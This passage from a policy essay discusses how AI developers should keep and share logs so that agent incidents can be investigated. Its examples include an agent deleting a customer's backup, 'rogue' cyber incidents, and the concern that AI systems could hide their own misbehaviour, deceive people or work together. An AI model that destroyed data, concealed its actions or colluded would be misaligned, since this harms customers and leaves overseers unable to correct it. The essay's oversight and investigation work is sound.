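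Hashing keeps even less of the meaning, so an investigator couldn't tell that two files were nearly identical. A keyed hash still shows that the same customer or file appears in several incidents, because the same text always gives the same code. Adding a new random string to each entry before hashing removes that link, although someone who has the original text and the string can still confirm a match.

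Replacing each personal name with a consistent placeholder is usually the best compromise. If an agent sends Anna's invoice to Ben, the log still shows the mistake when the names become "Person 1" and "Person 2", but not when both become "[NAME]". The developer should keep the original under stricter controls, since the actual name or email address might turn out to matter. A log with placeholders is not anonymous if somebody can match them to people.

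### A tiered arrangement

These conflicts are easier to manage if the developer divides the evidence into three tiers.

The first tier contains the fields that go into every incident report. They mainly identify the system, describe the event and give any measured rates. They include no customer text, so sharing them should rarely create a privacy problem, even under rules as strict as those that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025.

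The second tier holds full transcripts, tool logs and copies of files. The developer encrypts them and deletes them after a set period unless someone suspects an incident. Few staff should have access, and the system should record every time someone opens a file. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour (METR, *Updates*). An agent must therefore have no control over how long its logs are kept.

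When a customer, employee or monitor reports a suspected incident, a freeze should stop the deletion of relevant evidence immediately. If staff have to confirm the incident first, the logs may expire while they are still discussing it. For the deleted backup, the freeze should cover:

- the customer's related sessions and the storage system's logs
- the exact software builds, prompts and model snapshot
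- a random sample of ordinary runs from the same period, chosen without looking at their outcomes

A developer can easily forget to preserve the random sample of ordinary runs along with the failed run, and those runs may have expired by the time it needs them as a baseline. The freeze on deletion also needs a review date and a person who can end it, or the temporary evidence will gradually become a permanent archive of customers' data.

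The third tier is material that only investigators should see, such as passwords, private source code and details of a security flaw that can still be exploited. They might inspect it on the developer's premises and take away only notes and approved excerpts.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of this arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which important kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't use it to check METR's reasoning.

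### What outside investigators need

In July 2026, METR published a list of questions that an investigation of serious agent misbehaviour should answer. The Decoder describes two groups of questions, the first of which concerns the behaviour itself: which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards, and how their reasoning changed. Investigators should also find out whether the agents deceived people, worked together or would have done something worse in other circumstances.

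The second group concerns causes. Investigators should ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would remove the cause. To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts or use the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
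- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training

For deeper investigations, METR also suggests retraining models without certain data and checking whether the behaviour changes. This could be expensive, but it would give much better evidence about training than reading transcripts alone. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

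When an investigation points to the model's weights, the developer should preserve the relevant training records as well as the run record. Suppose replays show that an older model leaves the backup alone and the new one deletes it. The developer can restore the old model, but it needs the training data to find out why the new one behaves differently and to avoid repeating the mistake.

Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to this list than the six days of access that OpenAI gave in the Hugging Face case. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access much like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about risks and incidents. METR can challenge a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers. Apollo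 Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for similar access because risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

However, METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. If the deleted backup had involved one of Anthropic's customers, METR would probably have needed to get the transcript from the customer or obtain separate permission to see it. Employee-level access is therefore most useful for incidents inside the developer, and customers still need to keep their own records.

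METR is also investigating Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents. The investigation was still under way in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's list of updates had no report on the incidents on 23 November 2026, but the list is incomplete, as it also lacks the assessment of AI research at Anthropic from earlier that month. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that this assessment is separate from the incident investigation.

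Preparing evidence for METR was useful even before METR had published any findings. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while assembling that evidence, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* also notes. A company that knows an outsider will check its files has a good reason to look for gaps first.

Without access to the records, outsiders may not even learn which system was responsible. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects cases of agent activity on the public internet. In one, an agent seemed to be searching historical newspapers across five archives, but the investigators couldn't identify its model or operator. Only the operator could supply the request the agent was given and its configuration.

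Giving outsiders more access gives data another way to leak. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole an API key for public models through a researcher's badly secured application. METR believes they accessed no sensitive data, although they could in principle have reached some sensitive model outputs. Investigators should meet the same security standard as the developer, and having them read transcripts in a secure room may be safer than sending out thousands of copies.

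Access also depends heavily on the developer's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed a US agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The agency could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts. They point out that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident. Their proposal would protect certain confidential information and limit investigations to incidents that meet clear triggers.

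This would stop a company from deciding which questions an investigator may ask. It would still need retention rules, because a legal order can't recover a transcript that the company deleted before anyone noticed the incident.

### Will longer forms reduce reporting?

Companies may object that a long mandatory form will discourage people from reporting. A small business that has just lost its files has more urgent work than looking up which scaffold commit it was running. Employees may also decide that a near miss isn't worth an hour of paperwork, so the developer never hears about it.

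Evidence from drug safety gives this objection some support, since reports in VigiBase's longer format were only half as likely to be well documented as those in the older one. But that comparison doesn't show whether the longer format caused people to send fewer reports, and other differences between countries and reporters could explain part of the gap in completeness.

The best response is to keep the form short, which worked well for the Danish drug authority, and to have the product attach the technical fields automatically.

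A small deployer may have to build the logging before it can collect anything automatically, and staff still have to review sensitive material before sharing it. Regulators could accept a short first report and require more only for serious incidents, with the logs kept unchanged in the meantime.

Fear of punishment may discourage reporting even when the form is easy to fill in. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System therefore removes reporters' names, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise pilots for accidental violations they report within ten days. NASA, which runs the system, can't ask a reporter further questions after removing the name, so it contacts them for any missing details first. An AI incident scheme could do the same, and freeze the relevant logs while the reporter can still be asked to identify the run.
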